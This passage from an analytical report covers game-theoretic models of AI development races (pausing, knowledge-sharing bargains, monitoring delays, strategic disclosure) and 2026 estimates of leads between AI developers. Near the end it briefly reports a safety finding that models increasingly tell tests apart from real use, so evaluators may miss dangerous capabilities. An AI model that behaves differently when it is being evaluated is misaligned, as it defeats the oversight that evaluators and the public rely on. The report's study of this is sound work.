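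Even in this model, a lead can restore caution. If reliable monitoring shows that the laggard will not be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the threat of being beaten and deploy only when the prize justifies the risk. This caution may not last, because once the laggard can deploy and sees that the leader is about to, it may rush out an unsafe system first, much like the frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

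The two papers disagree about what would happen after a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the accident slows the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers post a large deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. Only the deployer would bear that penalty, so it would not cancel out as the shared risk does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that convinced both firms that the danger was greater could by itself move them from a range where only racing is stable to one where pacing is possible. Their firms can see each other slow down and respond, which seems closer to the years of development before a final deployment. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless, which fits the last days better.

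### How a wider gap affects the choice to pause

Roussel and colleagues ask how the gap between two states affects each one's willingness to hold back. In their model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, while pausing makes its system completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, so "pause" here means taking every precaution rather than abandoning the race.

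A safe win has a payoff of 1 and a disaster has a payoff of −*C*, where *C* can be greater than 1. In the main case, losing has a payoff of 0. The chance of winning follows the same formula as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a decisiveness of 10. A state that races while its rival pauses gets an advantage equivalent to an extra 0.15 of capability.

The appendix gives formulas for the cost at which each state would switch to pausing. The table uses them to show the outcome at four gaps.

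| Gap | Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Only the laggard racing | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | *C* below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | *C* below 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |

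As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway and racing mainly adds danger, while the laggard becomes less willing. If two developers are level and one pauses, racing would raise the other's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If the other is 0.2 behind, racing would more than triple its chance, from 12 to 38 percent.

A wider gap can therefore prevent a mutual pause. If *C* is 3, two states that are 0.1 apart can both pause, provided each trusts the other to do so. If they are 0.2 apart, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The risk of disaster is then about 6 percent, still well below the 15 percent when both race.

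If *C* is 5, a gap helps the states avoid a race. States that are level might both pause or both race, depending on what they expect of each other. With any of the gaps in the table, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too, so they don't need to trust each other.

These results differ from those of Fudenberg and Koh, whose leader refuses to slow down when its lead is too long. They differ mainly in how much the leader loses by slowing down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, there is a single prize and the laggard's capability is fixed, so a leader far ahead gives up very little by pausing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more with every advance, and the laggard closes the gap while the leader waits. AI companies that sell each new system are probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a state that wants one decisive military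 advantage is closer to Roussel and colleagues' model.

The laggard also behaves differently than in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where it stops gambling if it falls far enough behind, because a failed gamble can cause a disaster on its own. Here only the winner's system is dangerous. A laggard with little hope of winning does no harm by racing unless it wins, so it has no reason to stop.

Roussel and colleagues believe that *C* is rising, at least as people perceive it. They point to warnings from researchers since 2023, the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how a government would weigh a possible disaster against losing to a rival. And if *C* kept rising, with a gap of 0.2, the leader would choose to pause well before the laggard did.

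### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader that waits for the laggard loses its lead. Stafford and Trager describe a bargain that removes the pressure to race while letting the leader keep its lead.

In the model, two states can fund research. Each discovery brings a continuing benefit, and the race ends when one of them turns out to be transformative AI, though nobody knows in advance which one it will be. The winner then gains a further benefit in every later period, and the loser is made worse off. Research also causes accidents that harm both states, but the leader can safely share knowledge it has already put into practice.

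Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without doing the research itself. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

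Both sides must prefer this to a race, and the gap affects them in opposite ways. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and -4 for losing.

| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
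| 1 | Accepts | Refuses | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Refuses | Accepts | Race |

At a gap of 1, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

Higher stakes can make a bargain easier to reach. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4 in the same example, the laggard would accept a bargain at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it never offers one. As the stakes rise, the leader is willing to share over a wider range of gaps, eventually including one at which the laggard is willing to stop.

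The bargain needs a gap of the right size only when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything, as in a patent race. If they are worth a great deal, neither side will stop, whatever the gap. The leader will also share its knowledge with a laggard, however far behind, if the laggard's accidents would do the leader more harm than the knowledge is worth. Commercial AI research already pays for itself in part, so a long lead alone seems unlikely to end it.

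The leader could offer money instead, but this can fail through backward induction similar to that in the 1983 patent race. A laggard that takes payments and does no research falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries. Eventually it is no longer a threat, and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and would start racing just before then. The leader expects that too and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so they never make the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to return to the race if the leader cheats. Payments can still work in some cases, such as when discoveries are so rare that the laggard would collect for a long time.

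Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Many other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final text commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect because the objectors were close enough to a bomb to win concessions, but most were not so close that they preferred to build one.

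The treaty is evidence that such a bargain is possible, but weaker evidence that the bargain depends on the gap. The leaders already had nuclear weapons, so they were not asking anyone to let them finish first, and some states that signed also received security guarantees. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States regarded the treaty as a promise of assistance.

Its effect on proliferation is also hard to separate from other causes. Nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. An AI leader would face a similar problem, because the knowledge it shared to keep a laggard out of the race would also help the laggard if it later rejoined.

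## What happens when a rival's progress is seen late or doubted

Most of the pauses and bargains described so far depend on each side immediately seeing what the other is doing. But a company may learn only months later that its rival has stopped or sped up, and it may doubt that the rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh study both problems in *Racing to Ruin*. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they add a delay between building a system and deploying it.

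### Why instant observation limits the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms start level and advance at the same fixed speed. Each can stop but can't start again. A disaster can happen only while at least one is still advancing. After both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose a year of development raises a firm's profits by 50 percent and lowers its rival's by 25 percent, and the annual disaster rate starts low and doubles with each year of development. A firm whose rival has already stopped keeps developing until the disaster rate reaches 50 percent, because at that point the danger matches its profit growth.

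Suppose both firms are still racing when the rate reaches 50 percent. If one stops, the other sees that it is now the only firm advancing and stops too, so either firm can end the race on its own. If both continued, both would be worse off, because each firm's progress would reduce the other's profits while the danger grew. Both firms therefore stop by this point in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh describe the limit as the point where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop.

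Both firms would prefer to stop earlier. While they advance together, each firm's profits grow by only 25 percent a year, so they would do best to stop together when the disaster rate reaches 25 percent. But if one firm stopped then, its rival would continue alone until the rate reached 50 percent. Competition therefore adds a year to the race, and the chance of a disaster in that year is about 30 percent.

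If market shares respond very strongly to differences in capability, one firm may stop first and let the other build a lead. The leader then stops before the limit, though never earlier than a firm would if its rival had not developed the technology.

The limit depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. If they could restart, their threats to do so might push the race past the limit or help them stop earlier. The limit also depends on the danger ending when the race does. If existing systems stayed dangerous, a firm would weigh the growth in its profits against the growth in the danger, so a severe but steady danger would not stop it. A firm already facing a high risk would also have less to lose by adding to it.

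### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm learn that the other has stopped only after a random delay. News arrives at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. A firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still improving, and it remains exposed to the danger that rival creates.

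Their main example uses the profit figures above, a discount rate of 10 percent, and a constant disaster rate of 1 per period. If a period is a year, a race has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within the first year. The danger is past the limit from the start, so firms that could observe each other without delay would stop at once. The table gives each firm's payoff, in years of profit at the starting rate, when one firm stops and the other stops as soon as it finds out.

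| Average delay | First firm to stop | Second firm to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 10 years | 1.38 | 2.86 |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 |

Racing forever is worth 1.18 to each firm, so stopping first pays only if the average delay is shorter than 15 years. The formula for the critical rate, where α and β mean the same as before, *r* is the discount rate and λ is the disaster rate, is

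*r*α / (λ − α + β) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15.

If news travels more slowly than this, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain if the firms follow it. Each firm keeps going because it expects the other to keep going, and because the other probably wouldn't notice a stop until too late. Other equilibria, in which both firms stop, still exist.

The critical delay is fifteen years, even though the race will probably end in disaster within a year or two, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Even a small chance of being noticed in time is therefore worth taking. The critical delay is shorter for a less dangerous technology, falling to seven years if the disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 1. It would be five years if the firms discounted the future at 30 percent a year instead of 10.

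When news travels faster than the critical rate, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. As the table shows, each would still rather stop second, so each has a reason to hold out, hoping the other stops first. Economists call this a war of attrition. With an average delay of one month, stopping second is worth 0.54 years of profit more than stopping first. But each year of racing together costs each firm about 7.5 years of profit, so holding out for 26 days cancels that gain.

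Faster news reduces this advantage but doesn't change what a rival loses by holding out. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once news is fast enough, the race overshoots the limit by an average distance that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. A shorter delay also made rivals give up sooner in the 1983 patent race model, but there the reason was that a laggard could no longer catch up unseen.

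### When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if it saw a reason to. Fudenberg and Koh now let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. A company whose managers thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way, so a crazy type need not be irrational in the ordinary sense.

Rational firms can then stop in two ways. They can both stop on a date that each expects the other to keep, without waiting for news, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. The table uses the same example with an average delay of two years.

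| What the firm does | Payoff if the rival is rational | Payoff if the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on the shared date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Races past the date until it learns that the rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, and a rational rival follows on hearing of it | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Races forever, as does its rival | 1.18 | 1.18 |

A firm that keeps to the shared date gains 4.55 over one that waits for proof if its rival is rational, and loses 0.44 if the rival is not. Keeping the date is worthwhile if the chance of a rational rival is at least 8.7 percent. Stopping first gains only 2.07 over racing forever and risks the same loss of 0.44, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 17.4 percent.

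| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the highest zone, the chance that two rational firms never stop has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. If each firm sees a 25 percent chance that the other is rational, the limit is 40 percent. At 50 percent, it is about 4 percent. However, trust cannot prevent disaster if a rival really will never stop, because the rival keeps racing after the rational firm stops.

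A little trust is not always enough. The thresholds are low in this example because racing is nearly suicidal, so a firm loses little by stopping in vain. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, both firms would race to disaster in every equilibrium unless each believed there was at least a 38 percent chance that the other was rational.

If the average delay in news falls from two years to six months, the payoff from stopping first against a rational rival rises from 3.24 to 6.27, and the payoff from racing until the rival's stop is confirmed rises from 5.45 to 8.08. Keeping the shared date therefore becomes less attractive compared with waiting for proof, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

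Suppose that each firm sees an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational:

- With an average delay somewhat longer than 2.3 years, rational firms can stop together.
- With a delay between 2.3 years and about 7 months, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.
- With a delay shorter than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

The improvement at the end of this list is only partial. Rational firms can no longer rely on stopping together, so one has to stop first. Even with instant news, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most 30 percent.

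This reversal, in which better monitoring first destroys early stopping and then restores it, also needs a particular level of trust. In the example, the chance that a rival is rational must be between about 7 and 12 percent. Firms that trust each other more can start relying on one of them to stop first while the shared date still works. The result is a reason to be careful with partial improvements in monitoring when rivals barely trust each other, but a weak argument against monitoring in general.

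### When new systems stay hidden until deployment

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a delay in seeing a rival's progress hides cheating on an agreed pace, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it hides a firm's restraint from its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's latest system becomes public only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag *L*. Profits and danger come only from deployed systems. The pact is the same as before, except that permanent racing starts only when a firm sees a breach. A firm that breaks the pact can therefore race for a time *L* before its rival responds. By then it is ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is again the speed of safety progress. Since both firms race from then on, the firm that broke the pact keeps this lead until disaster strikes.

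The values from the earlier example show how long a lag the pact can survive: α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. The hazard is now a constant 0.9 whenever deployed systems are above the safety threshold. Pacing forever is still worth

*P*(0) = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

The value of cheating, *B*(*L*), has two parts. While the rival is still pacing, the cheater's profits grow by α − β*g* = 1.5 per period. Discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their value by 3.9, so it shrinks at a net rate of 2.4. Once the rival races too, profits grow by only α − β = 1, and the net rate is 2.9. Adding the two parts gives

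*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*) / 2.9.

With no lag, cheating is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, which is the value of an open race. With a very long lag, it approaches 1/2.4, or 0.417. The pact breaks down where *B*(*L*) = 0.4:

e^(−2.4*L*) = (1/2.4 − 0.4) / (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.232,

so *L* = −ln(0.232) / 2.4 ≈ 0.61.

Pacing therefore continues only if the lag is at most about 0.61 periods, or about six years if a period lasts ten years, as before. A cheater that stayed hidden for that long would have a lead equal to three years of work at full speed.

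A six-year lag is far longer than a company would normally keep a finished system to itself, so hidden progress is hardly an obstacle in this case. But the answer changes quickly with the hazard, so the next table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Disaster rate above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which the pact survives |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
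| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

When the danger is 10 percent or more, each firm would rather pace than race even if its rival never noticed which it did, so the firms don't need to watch each other. Below 5 percent, no amount of openness makes pacing possible. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and level of danger considered here, so a short lag can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

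Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organization such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that follows a company's research from the inside. In the model, such an evaluator shortens the lag and may save the pact in the range from 5 to 10 percent.

Hidden progress would probably be more harmful than is implied by the assumption that undeployed systems bring neither profit nor danger. A company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so it would gain more from each month of secrecy. The model might also cause a disaster before anyone outside the company knew it existed. The gap between companies' internal and released models, which METR has begun to study, could therefore matter more than the table suggests.

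### Whether a leader should reveal its lead

In that model, openness sustains a pact between evenly matched firms. A leader that wants its rival to drop out has to weigh openness differently, because news that discourages the rival may also help the rival compete.

Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, studies a leader that has finished the first stage of a project while its rival has not. Only the leader knows the quality of its result, which is a number between 0 and 1. The leader can quit or pay to continue, and it can publish the result or keep it secret. Publishing shows the rival that the leader is committed to the project, but it also lets a rival with a worse result close part of the gap.

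A numerical case shows how these effects compete. Continuing costs 0.5, and a finished product is worth (1 + *x*)/2 on average, where *x* is the quality of the first-stage result. If both firms finish, competition reduces what each earns by 20 percent. A rival that believes the leader has quit will continue with any result at all. If it knows that the leader is continuing, it needs a result of at least 0.25. If publication also lets the rival close half the gap in quality, the equilibrium is:

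| Quality of the leader's result | What the leader does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Quits |
| 0.18 to 0.31 | Continues and publishes |
| Above 0.31 | Continues in secret |

The leader hides its best results because publishing them would help the rival too much. If it published a result of 0.6, even a rival's worthless result would rise to 0.3 and the rival would continue, so publishing would deter no one. Secrecy helps the rival less, and a rival that hears nothing still infers an 80 percent chance that the leader is continuing, so it drops out if its own result is below 0.19.

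If the rival could close only a tenth of the gap instead of half, every leader that continued would publish. Gill finds that larger spillovers make leaders more secretive in this range of costs. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* describes the same trade-off for firms that already compete in a market. News of an innovation discourages a competitor by showing that the innovator is efficient, but also encourages it by making it more efficient too.

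An announcement works as a signal in Gill's model because the rival can check it and because publishing has a small cost. A leader about to quit would not accept that cost, so publishing a result proves that the leader means to continue. A statement of intent alone does not prove this. Gill notes complaints that Microsoft announced software before developing it, to scare off competitors. Of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60 percent had a gap of at least six months between announcement and launch.

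Publication is also pointless if the rival already assumes that the leader is continuing. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the leader always continues and the rival expects this, so staying silent deters the rival as well as an announcement would. In the journal version, Gill (2008) reports that low development costs also let a leader deter its rival without disclosing anything. If continuing is cheap enough and competition mild enough, however, nothing the leader reveals will make the rival quit. A leading AI company seems closer to these cases than to the one in the table, since hardly anyone doubts that it will keep going. It would therefore gain little from proving its commitment, and could still lose by showing rivals how it got ahead.

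### When news of a lead encourages the rival

Even an announcement that reveals no methods may help a rival by showing that the goal is achievable. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two competitors who don't know whether the first of two stages can be completed. The longer a competitor works without success, the more it doubts that the stage can be completed. News that its rival has completed the stage removes this doubt, but also shows the competitor that it is behind.

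Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. Suppose research costs 1 a year, the first stage takes two years on average if it is feasible, the second takes four, and the discount rate is 10 percent. After finishing the first stage, the leader will continue for any prize of at least 4, but a laggard that learns it is a stage behind will continue only if the prize is at least 8.8. The leader's announcement that it has finished the first stage therefore drives the laggard out if the prize is 6. If the prize is 10, the laggard stays until the race ends, whereas without the announcement it might eventually have given up.

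A leader that announces its success can substantially encourage its rival. If both competitors start with a 50 percent belief that the first stage is feasible, a competitor that cannot see its rival's progress will lower that belief to 24 percent after two years of failure. The leader's announcement would raise it to 100 percent. If AI developers expect an enormous prize and doubt whether some approach will work, a leader that reveals its success may make its rival more determined.

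Public failure has the opposite effect. If the competitors in this example could see that neither had succeeded after two years, their belief would fall to 12 percent. Bimpikis and colleagues advise a contest organizer who wants as much effort as possible to keep progress secret for a time and then reveal it. Someone who wanted fewer developers in a dangerous race might instead publish failures promptly.

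Timing can also affect whether the leader reveals its progress. In *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), which also includes doubt about feasibility, a firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early enough in the race and conceals it if it comes later.

### When openness brings releases forward

A rival that can see the leader's progress may also release its own system sooner. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, consider two firms that keep improving their inventions until one of them applies for a patent. Waiting makes an invention more valuable, but the firm that files first has an advantage. When progress is public, each firm can see how close the other is to filing and wants to file just before it. The other expects this and wants to file earlier still, so both are willing to patent less valuable inventions.

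When firms keep their progress secret, patent races last longer on average and produce better inventions, because neither firm knows whether its rival is about to file. This effect weakens over time. As time passes without a patent, each firm thinks it more likely that its rival has something ready, and becomes willing to file for a less developed invention.

If releasing an AI system resembles filing a patent, openness about capability could make developers release systems sooner and with less testing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* seems to contradict this because its firms are watching for a different act. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent model, a rival's filing hurts a firm, so the firm hurries when it sees that the rival is close to filing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival's decision to stop makes both firms safer and encourages the other firm to stop too. The patent model includes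 no disaster, so it cannot show how firms would weigh the danger of an early release against the fear of being second.

The kind of information a leader reveals may therefore matter as much as the amount. In Gill's model, the harm from disclosure depends partly on how much detail the leader must give to convince its rival. An outside evaluator would reduce that harm if it confirmed a company's level of capability without describing its methods, and it could also confirm that the company was keeping to an agreed pace. But rivals would still learn that the new level was achievable.

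## How well the lead between AI developers can be measured

Most of the models described so far assume that rivals know the size of the gap between them, or learn it after a delay. In late 2026, outsiders can tell roughly which AI developers lead, but estimates of by how much differ widely. The estimates measure different things, and most cover only released systems.

### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, beating the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had risen by 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5, and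 at that rate a 5-point gap equals about three months of progress.

Before that release, it was not certain that OpenAI was ahead. Epoch also estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another, and it gave OpenAI's Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it in front. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and it then took the lead.

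Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, tracks the gap between American and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Chinese models trailed by 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap had fallen to about 3 percent by October. It also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Stanford's figure for March is less than a third of Bloomberg's for May, although the gap was supposedly shrinking.

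China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, also quotes two Chinese experts. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, estimates that China is two to three months behind. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in difficult reasoning and in using tools.

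Another comparison is between closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are about 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Zhang's estimate of two to three months looks too low.

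### Why the estimates disagree

A gap in test scores can shrink even when the laggard is not catching up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to build an index of mathematical ability from many tests. Its formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The table applies the formula, with *a* = 1, to a leader whose ability is always exactly one unit above the laggard's.

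| Laggard's ability minus the question's difficulty | Laggard's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 3 |

Two models can improve equally while the gap in their scores falls from 23 points to 3, because the test has become too easy for them. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. Differences that small may be random noise. But easy tests can't fully explain China's gains, because the Chinese model GLM-5.2 also reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents.

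An index such as Epoch's avoids the ceiling, but its units are conventional. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Percentages are even less meaningful. Fable 5.2's lead over Astra is about 3 percent of its score, but it would be about 7 percent if Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150.

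The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic's own version of the index does not match Epoch's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and other tasks for agents, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Epoch's April study found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. A company could therefore be well ahead in the work its developers had concentrated on and level with its rivals elsewhere.

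A lead measured in months is easier to understand than one measured in capability, but how large a capability gap it represents depends on how fast the leader is progressing. If the leader doubles its speed and the laggard stays six months behind, the gap in capability doubles.

The lead looks very different when measured in computing power rather than in months or scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of seven to one. A single capability gap like the one in Roussel and colleagues' model would therefore average a very large American lead in computing power with a small lead in another component. Bloomberg's analysts think Chinese companies follow a leaner approach that gives up some performance to save computing power, so the American advantage might matter more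 if progress came to depend more on scale.

### Capability that companies have not released

All of these comparisons could miss a company's most capable system if the company has not released it. The best public evidence about this comes from METR, the evaluation organization that Fudenberg and Koh suggest as a possible embedded evaluator. Anthropic showed METR confidential information about its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main result, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

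METR also plotted several unnamed internal models alongside public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) calculated from the chart that two of them differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates. At the charted pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. This is one reader's estimate. dprkay also believes that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model, so the gap doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic's next generation was.

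In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released a different kind of evidence, figures for the pretraining loss of the company's models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The figures include an unreleased model, which improves further on GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

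Pachocki proposes that developers use this measure to compare their progress. Its advantage is that a company can report it without releasing the model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in response. But he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. This omission can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

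Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz explains that it varies with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so a competitor could not repeat the test unless OpenAI shared it. For now, loss is a better measure of how fast one company is progressing than of which company is ahead.

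Delays before release can make the public gap between developers misleading, even when capabilities are measured accurately. Suppose one company releases each system a month after finishing it, while another spends four months on testing first. If the second company's system comes out three months after an equally capable one from the first, the two companies finished at the same time. The more careful company still appears to be behind, and it may feel pressure to shorten its testing.

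Testing is also becoming less reliable. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so evaluators may fail to notice dangerous capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

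### How a lead shrinks or jumps

A laggard can close part of the gap through distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the leader's answers to a large number of questions. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Distillation works only on a model that the laggard can query, so a leader protects its best model by keeping it internal and begins to lose its advantage once it releases the model. The copy is usually somewhat weaker than the original, so distillation is better suited to following the leader closely than to overtaking it.

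Theft can close a lead quickly. A laggard that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model as soon as it had enough chips, even if the leader had never released it. If the leader did not discover the theft, it would still think it was ahead. Stolen designs help more slowly, because the thief still has to build something with them. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centers.

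Rivals can legally narrow the gap by using published research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. If the two gains multiply, a newcomer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power it would have needed with 2019 methods and data. The experiments were far smaller than the training of a leading model, and the tests were fairly easy. Still, the results suggest that a leader may gain more by keeping its data private than by hiding its model designs.

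Access to chips can widen or narrow a lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 percent of all capacity ever added arrived in the latest year. A developer that lost access to new chips for a year would fall far behind in computing power, and one that found a new supplier could catch up quickly. Some of the supply is hidden. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

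A lead can also jump because one company's methods suddenly improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyze OpenAI's figures for 13 models. OpenAI measures loss as the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

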